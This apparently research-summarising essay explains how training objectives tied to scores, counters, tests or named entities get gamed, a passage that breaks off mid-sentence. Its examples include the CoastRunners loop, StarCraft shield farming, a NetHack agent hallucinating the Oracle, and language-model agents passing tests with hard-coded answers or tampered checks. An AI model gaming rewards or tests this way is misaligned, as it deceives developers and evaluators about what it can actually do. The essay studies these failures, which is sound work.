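# Training objectives defined by named things and environment quantities, and how they fail

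## How an objective points at something in the environment

Designers of learning systems often state an objective by pointing at something in the system's environment. It may be a quantity, such as a game score or the number of tests a program passes, or a particular named object, character, person or company. During training, a test checks, often millions of times, whether the system has met the objective, and the system can pass without serving the designer's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. The robot's reward depends on how little clutter is visible, so it can raise that reward by hiding things under the tables. The tidy house is the intended goal, and little visible clutter is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for that goal. "Proxy objective" also covers a stand-in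 that nobody wrote down and that the system came to pursue during training.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of the research on such objectives uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′*. The reward function gives the system a number for each situation or action. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, and it assigns a probability to each action available in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return. Training changes the policy in small steps that tend to raise the average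 return.

The designer's wishes affect training only as far as the reward function captures them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tells engineers to log measures of actual task performance separately from the training reward.

### The detector and the condition behind it

The simplest objective that points at something in the environment has this form:

R(s) = 1 if D fires in state s, and R(s) = 0 otherwise.

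The detector D is the coded or learned test that decides whether the named thing is present or the quantity has changed. The designer wants states in which some condition P holds, but training rewards states in which D fires. A computer must be able to work out D from data it has, such as pixels, a value in memory, a string of text or a radio signal, while P may concern facts that no sensor records.

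In an invented example, an office robot carries tools for an engineer called Ada, and its designer wants it to stay next to her. P is "Ada is within two metres of the robot". The robot cannot observe this directly, so the designer gives Ada a name badge with a radio tag, number 417, and writes a D that fires whenever the robot's reader picks up tag 417 within two metres. The referent of a name is the thing it picks out. The referent of "Ada" is the engineer herself, but D responds to the badge she usually wears.

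Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three specifications in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The ideal specification is a full description of what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room in good time and breaks nothing. The design specification is the formula the designer puts into the system, such as a bonus for keeping its distance from other objects and a penalty for slowness. The revealed specification is what the system does in use. For the office robot, P belongs to the ideal specification and the badge reader to the design specification, and neither determines what the trained robot will do on a day unlike its training days.

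### Quantities and named entities

An objective built on a quantity rewards a change in a number, such as points scored, damage dealt, height reached or tests passed. It uses the more general form of the reward function, written R(s, a, s′) in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because the detector compares a reading before the action with one after it. Such objectives are appealing mainly because the number is often already available. They fail when the agent changes the number without doing the intended task. In the game CoastRunners, a boat circled for points instead of finishing its race. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes among its examples language models that wrote trivial or hard-coded answers to pass tests without solving the general problem.

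A named entity is a particular thing that an objective picks out by a name or label, such as a specific coin, character or company. The detector has to identify the entity as well as determine whether anything has happened. In a game, the program may store the object's identity in memory, which makes the check exact. Outside a game, the detector has to rely on signs of identity, such as a face, a badge or a company's name on an invoice, which can be present even when the entity is not.

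The two kinds overlap, because a score belongs to a particular player and damage is done to a particular target. A small choice in the code can also turn an objective about a named entity into a counter. Suppose the designer of the office robot gives 1 point for each arrival at Ada's side instead of 1 point for each step spent there. A robot that reaches her and stays collects 1 point. If it instead keeps stepping out of range and back, it collects another point every two steps, or 45 more over the next 90 steps.

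### Three places where the badge can fail

In this example, each run lasts 100 steps, the robot needs ten steps to reach whatever it heads for, and there is no discounting, so the return is a plain count. The robot can fail Ada because of the detector, what it learned, or a later change in who wears the badge.

| Situation | What the robot does | Steps on which D fires | Steps on which P holds |
|---|---|---|---|
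| Ada hangs up her badge after step 40 and goes to a meeting | Stays with Ada | 30 | 90 |
| The same | Stays with the badge | 90 | 30 |
| Training runs with Ada at her desk throughout, badge on | Goes to Ada | 90 | 90 |
| The same | Goes to the desk | 90 | 90 |
| Ada has moved to another floor | Goes to her old desk | 0 | 0 |
| Badge 417 now belongs to Ben | Follows the badge | 90 | 0 |

When Ada hangs her badge on the hook by the door, D fires even if she is elsewhere. If the training runs include days when she does this, waiting by the hook brings three times the return of following Ada, so training pushes the policy towards waiting there. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

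*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal version. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), that is, if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The top two rows of the table are such a pair, with the count of D as one reward and the count of P as the other. The definition is cautious because it counts the functions as hackable if any such pair exists, even if a given training run never comes across one.

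Training runs do come across such exchanges, and language models can make them with no training on the task at all. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles for testing safety, into text tasks with a reward that the model could observe and a safety objective that it could not. The models scored high on the observed reward and poorly on the hidden one from the start, and reinforcement learning on the observed reward widened the gap. (Usage varies here. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates "reward hacking" with what models learn during training, and studies specification gaming as something they do after deployment.)

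Now suppose that D is correct. In every training run Ada wears her badge and sits at her desk, so D fires exactly when P holds. A robot that goes to Ada and a robot that goes to the desk collect the same 90 points, so the reward does not favor either. The desk may well be easier to learn, since it never moves. After training, Ada moves to another floor. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met afterwards. A robot that learned to go to the desk still steers around the chairs, but it parks beside an empty desk, and D correctly does not fire.

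Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. The standard demonstration uses the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach a coin at the end of each level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents ran past it. A robot that jams itself in a doorway on a new floor has also failed to generalize, but this is not goal misgeneralization because the robot is not pursuing anything. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task well. Under this definition, the system need not contain any inner representation of a goal, as long as its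 behaviour amounts to doing some other task well.

The failure in the last row of the table can happen even if the training runs had no flaw and the robot learned the right lesson from them. Suppose the robot learned to follow badge 417 wherever it went, and Ada never took the badge off. She then leaves the firm, and the office manager gives the badge to Ben. The code of D and the policy are unchanged, but the badge now refers to a different person, which is a change of referent. The same problem would arise if the designer had typed "stay next to Ada" into a system that looks names up in the staff directory, and a new employee was also called Ada. Whether the robot has failed depends on what the designer meant. If the designer wanted it to serve whoever holds Ada's job, and Ben now holds it, then following Ben is correct. "Next to Ada" is ambiguous between the person and the job, and the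 training runs wouldn't have shown the designer this because Ada fitted both readings.

The reward log only partly distinguishes these failures. If somebody keeps computing the reward after training, goal misgeneralization shows up as a drop from 90 to 0, but a policy that has stopped learning won't change in response. If the badge is on its hook or on Ben, the log still shows 90, and only a separate check on Ada would reveal the problem.

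The failures can also combine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a designer may specify a goal imperfectly and the goal may then also generalize badly. A robot whose training rewarded it for waiting by the coat hook might learn to go to that corner of the room, and keep going there after someone has moved the hook, when it would earn nothing even by the faulty measure. The definitions are also imprecise. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the definition of goal misgeneralization from Langosco and colleagues semi-formal, because it makes goal-directedness precise but leaves open how low a reward has to be to count as low. Shah and colleagues call their own account of capability provisional. Specification gaming and a change of referent differ in timing. When the designer wrote the detector, it already had the gap that a badge on a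 hook exposes, whereas Ben's badge created a new gap later.

### Why designers use such objectives anyway

The intended goal is often too rare to reward directly. The office robot's purpose is to have the right tool at hand when Ada needs one, which might happen twice in a working day. At one step per second, an eight-hour day has 28,800 steps, so the reward would be available on only two of them, and an untrained robot would almost certainly be somewhere else both times. It could go for weeks without a single reward. But it can end up next to Ada by chance within minutes. Even P was therefore already a stand-in, which the designer chose because it happens more often. According to Rudner and Toner, one of the main difficulties of specification is that systems struggle to learn even simple objectives that take a long time or many sequential decisions to reach.

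In other cases the goal is too vague to write down. Amazon wanted software that would rate strong job candidates highly, but nobody has a formula for a strong candidate. The company used the résumés of people it had hired instead, so its tool learned to rate applicants by how closely they resembled past hires. According to Rudner and Toner, engineers found after some months that it marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", in line with the gender disparity in Amazon's hiring. Developers of large language models face the same difficulty at a larger scale. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the models' training rewards as proxies that developers build from human annotations, labels by other AI systems or programs that check answers, because they cannot directly observe what they want from a response.

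Proxies can also be useful. Rudner and Toner note that machine learning has advanced fastest on tasks with good-enough proxies. For example, "misclassify as few of these labelled images as possible" has worked well as a proxy for "classify any image correctly". Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and others, which found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. The office robot, for instance, would probably help Ada more after a month of rewards for proximity than after a month of waiting for her to need a spanner. But according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a high proxy reward goes with real quality only early in training. The two separate later, as optimization moves the model towards outputs unlike those that developers used to build the proxy.

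## Rewards computed from scores and counters

A counter records events, such as a target hit or a monster killed. Designers reward a rising count because those events usually happen on the way to the intended goal. But an agent that can repeat the events without getting closer to that goal can keep increasing its return.

An agent can also change the reading in a way the designer did not anticipate. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down instead. To rule this out, the designer would also have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

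The reward can also count something as abstract as novelty. In an account collected by Dharna and colleagues, a developer named Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for every screen that looked different enough from all the previous ones. The agent left the starting room, as he had hoped, but then stopped in the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. After he raised the threshold for what counted as different, the agent explored the rest of the map.

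### When looping beats finishing

Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a course, which ends the run, and 10 points for every 10-step loop it completes beside the course. Looping for 100 steps earns as much as finishing, and looping for 110 steps or more earns more. Raising the reward for finishing to 1,000 points only moves the break-even point to 1,000 steps.

An agent that can tell when the run will end scores even higher by looping first and finishing at the last moment. If the finish is 50 steps away and the run lasts 1,000 steps, the agent earns 950 + 100 = 1,050 points. The log would show a completed course, although the agent spent 95% of its time in the loop.

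Discounting only partly helps, because it shrinks the distant prize as well as the later loops. With γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth 10γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰), or about 94.6 points, and finishing after n steps is worth 100γⁿ, so finishing is better only if the finish line is at most five steps away. With γ = 0.95, the loop is worth about 14.9 points, and the agent still loops if the finish line is more than 37 steps away.

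### CoastRunners

The best-known real case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the goal of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, to be finishing the race quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

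The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored about 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning one given for steps toward a goal. The game's makers had chosen these points to guide human players, and the researchers adopted them along with the score. According to Dharna and colleagues, using the in-game score as the reward was standard practice at the time. They also point out that the reward function alone did not determine the outcome. Without the lagoon, or with the targets laid out a little differently, the same reward might have produced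 a boat that raced.

OpenAI did not report a fix for the game but listed three research directions: imitating human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race; asking people to evaluate the agent's runs; and inferring a "common sense" reward function from many similar games. It warned that the third could transfer a wrong lesson, since an agent trained on games where leaving the road carries a small penalty might treat it as minor in a setting where it isn't. Rewarding each target only once would have prevented this particular loop, although it would not have made the score a measure of racing.

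### StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a benchmark of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, but agents rewarded only for winning would hardly ever learn to win most of them. To help agents learn, the designers wrote the faulty default reward, which also gives points for damage dealt and enemy units killed, with a special bonus for victory.

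Units of one faction, the Protoss, have shields that absorb damage and slowly recharge. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the trained policies did not eliminate these units when they had the chance, but repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how this developed during training. In one battle, three units that shoot from a distance face five Protoss units that are far stronger at close quarters. After a short period of training, the agents won almost every time. With further training on the same reward, the average return rose quickly, but the win rate fell and became unstable. A developer who watched only the return would have missed this decline.

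According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers patched the exploit. But the 2021 experiments ran into it two years after the benchmark was released, so at least one version in use still had the fault. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a later reimplementation called SMAX, which gives half of the total return for damage and half for winning. If damage can never contribute more than its half, a team that has already collected that half gains no reward by letting its enemies recover.

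The other option, which the original benchmark also offers, is to reward only the result, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Jakob Foerster recalled that in early experiments without the extra rewards, total reward rose and training seemed to be working. But the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learning system controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite competently. The reward correctly reflected who won, but it didn't depend on which system had done the fighting. The designers changed how the software handled the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

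### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

To win NetHack, a dungeon game, a player has to go down through more than 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and climb back to the surface. A program can detect a win easily, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the in-game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper, among other things. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard software for this research, called it "questionable" whether such a reward was enough to train agents to solve the game.

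The following year, a public competition ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins), then by median score, then by mean score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No agent ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. Higher scores generally go with better play, and winning human runs average 6.98 million points. But a player can win with only 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with as low a score as possible.

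The competition also rotated the starting character. A team could raise its median most by scoring higher with weak characters, such as the Tourist and the Healer. Some entries deliberately stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where a weak character meets fewer dangerous monsters. Hambro and colleagues think this probably contributed to the very high number of deaths from starvation, since an agent that doesn't explore can easily run out of food. Other entries ended their runs after reaching a certain score, to save time. The winning entry had a median score of 5,300, only just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score.

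Dharna and colleagues' description of agents that learned to camp in the early levels and kill monsters for points is too strong for the leading entries. Hand-written programs took the top three places overall, and the best entry in the neural track combined a neural network with a great deal of hand-written code. The contestants had read the ranking rule and programmed accordingly, so the incentive largely influenced them. Staying near the surface can also be sensible preparation. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) reports that the winning program kept to the first level until its character had reached experience level 8, and then went down quickly. NetHack is good evidence that the score can rise without progress towards a win, but it is weaker evidence than the StarCraft battle that a learning agent will find a way to raise the score like this.

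Since then, researchers have mostly responded by measuring something else. *BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models, uses records of human games to estimate how likely a player is to win after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level. An agent's progress is the higher of the two estimates. Each level counts only once, so further kills at the same level add nothing. The method assumes that an agent on dungeon level 10 is in about as good a state as a human player who got there, which may be wrong for an agent that runs straight down the stairs.

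Researchers still use the score as a training reward. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language agents on the change in NetHack score at each step, but also reports the BALROG measure because the score doesn't always match progress towards winning. *TextQuests* (2025) found the same weakness in the built-in scores of Infocom's text adventures, which were meant to reward human players for exploration and cleverness, so it counts checkpoints on the way to the end instead. In two games, *Moonmist* and *Witness*, players can often complete the story without the maximum score.

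### Paying for progress without paying for loops

Designers who need frequent rewards can choose a form of payment that makes loops worthless. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the distance the boat has covered along the course. On each move from s to s′, the agent receives its original reward plus

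F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Take γ = 1 and a loop that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where sₙ is s₀ again. The added payments are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) = 0.

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, and the agent loses whatever it gained on the way out when it returns to its starting state.

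*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent steering a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to a goal but not penalized for moving away. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances and collected reward indefinitely. Suppose one lap takes it from 10 metres away to 9, 8, 9 and back to 10. If each metre closer earns 1 point and moving away loses none, a lap earns 2 points. If the reward is instead the change in Φ, with Φ equal to minus the distance, the four steps earn +1, +1, −1 and −1, and a lap earns nothing. The StarCraft designers could have used minus the enemies' total health and shields as a potential. When an enemy recovered 50 shield points, the team would then have lost the 50 points it had earned by damaging it.

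With γ below 1, the discounted extra rewards over n steps add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run began. This adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the policy that was best under the original reward is still best.

One limit of this guarantee is that, in runs that end, the potential of the final state must be the same for every ending. Designers usually set it to zero. The reward in the NetHack score task is the change in score at each step. With γ = 1, this is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with the score as the potential, and it adds up to the final score over a run. The loop argument doesn't help here, because an agent that returns to the same corridor after killing another monster has a higher score and so is in a different state. If the designer also set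 the potential to zero at the end, the last reward would cancel everything the agent had accumulated.

The method also leaves the original reward unchanged. If that reward is the CoastRunners score, the agent still has the same incentive to stay in the lagoon. A poor potential can also slow learning, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. For example, using dungeon depth as the potential in NetHack could slow learning because agents sometimes have to backtrack or enter side branches, and the last part of the game is a climb back up. The shaping term would penalize the agent for each level it climbed.

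### Rewards that mix means with ends

Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for the change in potential. Much more often, people reward the agent for every step it spends in a promising state. Marklund and colleagues study how much damage this can do when that state is only a means to what the person wants.

Their definition uses two functions. The true reward r(s) expresses what the person values for its own sake. The value V\*(s) is how much more reward than the long-run average the agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts optimally. A state can have a low reward and a high value, like a dentist's waiting room. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if

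c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

for some c > 0, some number k and some β between 0 and 1, with 0 excluded. The constants c and k only stretch and shift the scale, which makes no difference to which policy is best. β is the degree of conflation. At β = 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value.

The example environment has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What can happen next |
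|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | The agent stays, or tries to leave and reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | The agent stays, or moves to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M | The agent returns to the common state |

The best policy always tries to move on. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state, so a full circuit averages 102 steps and earns 999 points, or about 9.8 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

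The next case mixes in a tenth of the value. The instrumental goal's value is about 979 points above the common state's, because the big reward is one step away. The terminal goal's value is about 990 points above the common state's. The table shows the effect on the two policies.

| Reward function | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Average if the agent keeps moving | Average if it stays at the instrumental goal |
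|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 1,000 | 9.8 | −1 |
| Proxy with β = 0.1 | 0 | 97.0 | 999.0 | 10.7 | 97.0 |

The proxy hardly changes the reward at the terminal goal. But an agent that maximizes the proxy stays at the instrumental goal, where it earns nine times as much proxy reward as it would by moving on, and gets the lowest possible true reward. With these values of M and ε, the agent starts doing this when β is just over 0.011, so mixing in about 1% of value is enough to cause the failure.

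Marklund and colleagues prove the general version for this environment. For any minimum degree of conflation β\*, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the proxy has a true average reward of −1. Their proof shows that ε < β\*/3 and M > 9/β\*² are sufficient. For β\* = 0.1, that means ε below 1/30 and M above 900, and for β\* = 0.01, ε below 1/300 and M above 90,000. These conditions are stricter than necessary, as the 1% figure shows.

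The same value function does no harm when used as a potential. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal then receives a shaping reward of V\*(s) − V\*(s) = 0 on top of its reward of −1, and moving on remains the best policy.

It is so sensitive because, in this environment, the agent can't visit the rewarding state often and can stay as long as it likes in a state that has a high value but gives less reward than average. Both features are common in practice. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top rung of the ladder indefinitely. The game ends once the player completes the level, so the agent can receive the reward for the goal at most once, but it receives a reward on every step it stays on the rung.

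They also imagine an AI therapist for patients who compulsively wash their hands or check locks. Real therapists first ask patients to resist the urge for about a minute, then for longer periods. If the AI's reward counts successful short waits, it can earn more by repeating them than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming.

This kind of mixing can also arise when the reward function is learned instead of written by hand. A common approach is to ask people which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer. People prefer the stretch that leads somewhere good, but the usual method assumes that they are judging only the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps in this way, the method recovers V\* itself, up to a constant, which is complete conflation. In the example environment with ε = 0.01, an M only slightly above 1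 is then enough to produce the worst outcome.

The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and the authors expect their definition to be too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be exact mixtures of r and V\*. The example still shows that rewarding the steps a person would take can have worse effects than making the agent work in a human way.

### Agents scored by tests passed

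When language-model agents write software, their reward or benchmark score also often depends on how many of a developer's automatic tests the program passes. The developer wants a program that works on every input it will receive, but the tests check only a few of those inputs.

Suppose a program has to handle 1,000 kinds of input, and each of 20 tests checks a different kind. A program that stores the 20 expected answers passes every test but is right on only 2% of the inputs. A program that is right on 95% of the inputs passes all 20 tests with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the reward is given only for passing every test, the first program's average reward is nearly three times the second's. An agent may also be able to alter the tests or the code that runs them, in which case the program can pass without being right on any input.

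There's no loop here and the count has a maximum, so the remedies for loops don't apply. Rewarding each test only once changes nothing, and potential-based shaping would preserve the fault along with the rest of the reward. Scoring the program on tests the agent hasn't seen does help. On 20 hidden tests with other inputs, the stored answers would pass none, while the honest program would pass 19 on average. This works only if the agent can't find the hidden tests or tamper with the scoring.

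Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable an agent is. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If a model cheats in some runs, counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Suppose the estimate were 12 hours under the first rule and 240 hours under the second. Evaluators could not tell from the number of tasks passed alone whether the model could handle a day and a half of skilled work or several weeks of it. The gap would not measure how often the model cheated, though, because a handful of very long tasks can change such an estimate a lot.

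## Rewards that name a character: the NetHack Oracle

NetHack is also the setting for a well-documented objective that names one character, the Oracle. According to NetHack Wiki's *Oracle (level)*, she gives players hints about the game for a fee. She lives on a level called Delphi, which the game places between the fifth and ninth levels of the main dungeon. One task in *The NetHack Learning Environment* gives an agent 1,000 points for reaching her. The only other part of the reward is a penalty of 0.001 for each action that doesn't advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall.

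Reaching the Oracle normally takes long, careful play. The game builds a new dungeon for every run, so an agent can't memorize a route. It has to find between four and eight staircases, some behind locked or hidden doors, while the monsters become more dangerous with depth. The dungeon also branches, and the Oracle is in only one branch. The environment's designers trained agents on this task for a billion steps each, and the agents found her in only one lucky run.

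### What the test checks

The intended condition P is that the Oracle stands next to the agent. A program could test for this in at least three ways. It could check the game's internal record of which creature occupies a neighbouring cell. It could check the cell's glyph, one of 5,991 code numbers that specify what the game shows there. Or it could check the keyboard character shown there on a plain text screen, which is @ for the Oracle.

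Testing for @ would make the task far easier, because shopkeepers also appear as @ and an agent can meet one on the second or third level. Martin Klissarov and Pierluca D'Oro, whose agent exploited the actual test, explained that it checks for the Oracle's specific symbol in a cell near the agent. The detector D therefore appears to check the glyph, since their agent's trick couldn't have worked if D checked the internal record. In ordinary play the game shows the Oracle's glyph where she stands, so D fires when P holds.

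The designers probably chose this test for convenience. By default, the environment provides the map of glyphs, the on-screen message and the character's statistics, but leaves out many of the game's internal records. The designers also advertised that researchers could write new tasks from these data in a few lines of code. A test written this way depends on how the dungeon appears to the player, which the player can change.

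### An extra reward from a language model

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward, based on a language model's judgments, to give the agent something to learn from on the way down. NetHack shows a short message, such as "The door opens.", on about 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers recorded games played by other agents and gave pairs of these messages to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The model picked the message that suggested better play, or answered that neither did. It didn't see the map or choose any actions. The researchers prompted it to prefer agents that raise the game score.

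From half a million such pairs, the researchers trained a reward function r that gives each message a number. They treated the probability that the model prefers message a to message b as

P(a ≻ b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If "You descend the stairs." has a reward of 2 and "It's solid stone." has a reward of 0, the formula predicts that the model will choose the first message about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the model's answers as well as possible. Messages about opening doors, finding hidden passages and killing monsters were among those with the highest rewards, as were questions asking whether to eat a corpse on the floor.

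The researchers then set the reward to zero for the lower-ranked half of the messages, and divided the reward for each remaining message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the run. The agent therefore earns an eighth as much the second time a message appears. Even if it repeats the message forever, it earns only about 1.2 times the first reward in total, so it gains little from the loops that spoil many score-based rewards. Without this division, the agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to use objects that their available actions didn't let them use.

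Finally, they multiplied Motif's reward by 0.1 and the task reward by 10, and added the two. In their version of the task, reaching the Oracle earned 50 points, which became 500 in the sum. They had also scaled Motif's reward so that a new message one standard deviation above the average added 0.1 to the sum, which made reaching the Oracle worth as much as 5,000 such messages.

### How the agent met the test

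Klissarov and colleagues compared agents trained on each reward alone with agents trained on the sum.

| Reward during training | Success on the Oracle task | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | None | Learns nothing useful for the task |
| Motif's reward alone | None | Explores, fights and stays alive longer |
| The sum | About 30% | Stays on the first level and hallucinates |

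The original paper gives a success rate of about 30%, a figure its two lead authors have repeated, but Dharna and colleagues give 40% in their later retelling.

When the researchers watched the runs, they saw that the agent had reached its 30% success rate while almost never leaving the first level. The rate had looked like a breakthrough because no earlier method had made meaningful progress without learning from expert players. The agent survived on the first level for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and immediately ate the corpse.

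While a NetHack character hallucinates, the game shows each monster as a randomly chosen creature. The agent went up to another monster and did not attack it, though it usually would. The game might show this monster as a yeti, then as something else, and eventually as the Oracle. D then fired, and the run counted as a success even though the real Oracle was several levels below.

The agent did this despite being able to go deeper. On separate tasks that rewarded reaching the third or fourth level, agents trained with Motif made significant progress, while agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded.

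### Are the odds plausible?

A reader who knew NetHack well objected that the success rate looked too high for such a weak character. The game has about 385 types of monster. If it picks a new one at random each turn, the chance of seeing the Oracle at least once in n turns is

1 − (384/385)ⁿ.

This chance reaches 30% only after about 137 turns, and the hallucination lasts about 200. A character at the start of the game would be unlikely to survive that long beside a monster without fighting back. Over the full 200 turns, the chance is about 41%. To succeed in 30% of its runs from one corpse per run, the agent would have to eat a yellow mold and then survive all 200 turns next to a monster in about three quarters of all runs.

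One of the lead authors re-examined the agent's behaviour and found an explanation. Pressing Enter makes the game choose new appearances for the hallucinated monsters without advancing its clock, so the monster cannot attack. The agent stands next to it and presses Enter until the Oracle appears. The environment's published list of actions includes this key as the command for reading the next message. With 1,000 presses, the chance of seeing the Oracle is about 93%.

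The reply answers the objection about the odds, but it also changes the account of what the agent has to do. In the paper, the agent needs luck to survive the encounter, whereas an agent that uses Enter only has to get next to a monster while still hallucinating. The failed runs, 70% of the total, probably went wrong earlier, because no yellow mold turned up or because the character died. The author didn't report how often the agents pressed the key, so the calculation only shows that the explanation could account for the success rate.

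### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call this failure "misalignment by composition", meaning that training on a combination of rewards produces unwanted behaviour that training on each reward separately does not. They have some evidence that Motif's reward alone led to play that people would recognize as sensible. For example, agents trained on the game score killed their own pet in 99.4% of runs, because this earned points and stopped the pet from taking kills that would have earned the agent more. Agents trained on Motif's reward killed it in 33.4% of runs, although this figure varied widely between training runs.

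The evidence about the task reward is much weaker. An agent trained on it alone did nothing wrong because it learned nothing. The task reward was flawed from the beginning, because it gives an average of 15 points to a policy that hallucinates the Oracle in 30% of runs and none to one that never finds her. This ranking comes from the task reward, not from Motif's. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive, kill monsters and probably eat corpses, and these skills let it find the gap in D during training.

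The term therefore accurately describes what training produced in these experiments, but it could mislead readers into thinking that both reward functions were sound. It also describes a real problem for developers, who may train an agent on each part of a reward separately, see nothing wrong, and then combine the parts. A harmless result from the task reward alone is weak evidence of how a more capable agent would behave under it.

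A better language model might make the exploit more common by providing a more useful extra reward. In the original experiments, agents trained with judgments from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 met the test much more consistently than agents trained with judgments from two smaller versions. But in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference on this task between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. Model size may matter only until the model knows enough about NetHack to judge the messages.

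Rewording the prompt had a surprisingly large effect on the Oracle task. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt with almost the same meaning. It called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", told the model to comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement with respect to the goal. The two prompts led to similar results on the score task. But on the Oracle task, agents trained with the second prompt went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle, even though hallucinating would still have satisfied D.

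Two prompts are too few to show which features of the wording matter. But if the researchers had started with the second one, they might have concluded that the test was sound.

### When the appearance costs less than the thing

D failed because the agent could produce the Oracle's appearance more cheaply than it could reach the Oracle. Suppose an agent can produce the appearance with probability p_A at an average cost of c_A, and reach the real thing with probability p_T at an average cost of c_T. If the detector gives the same reward R in both cases, the appearance earns more on average when

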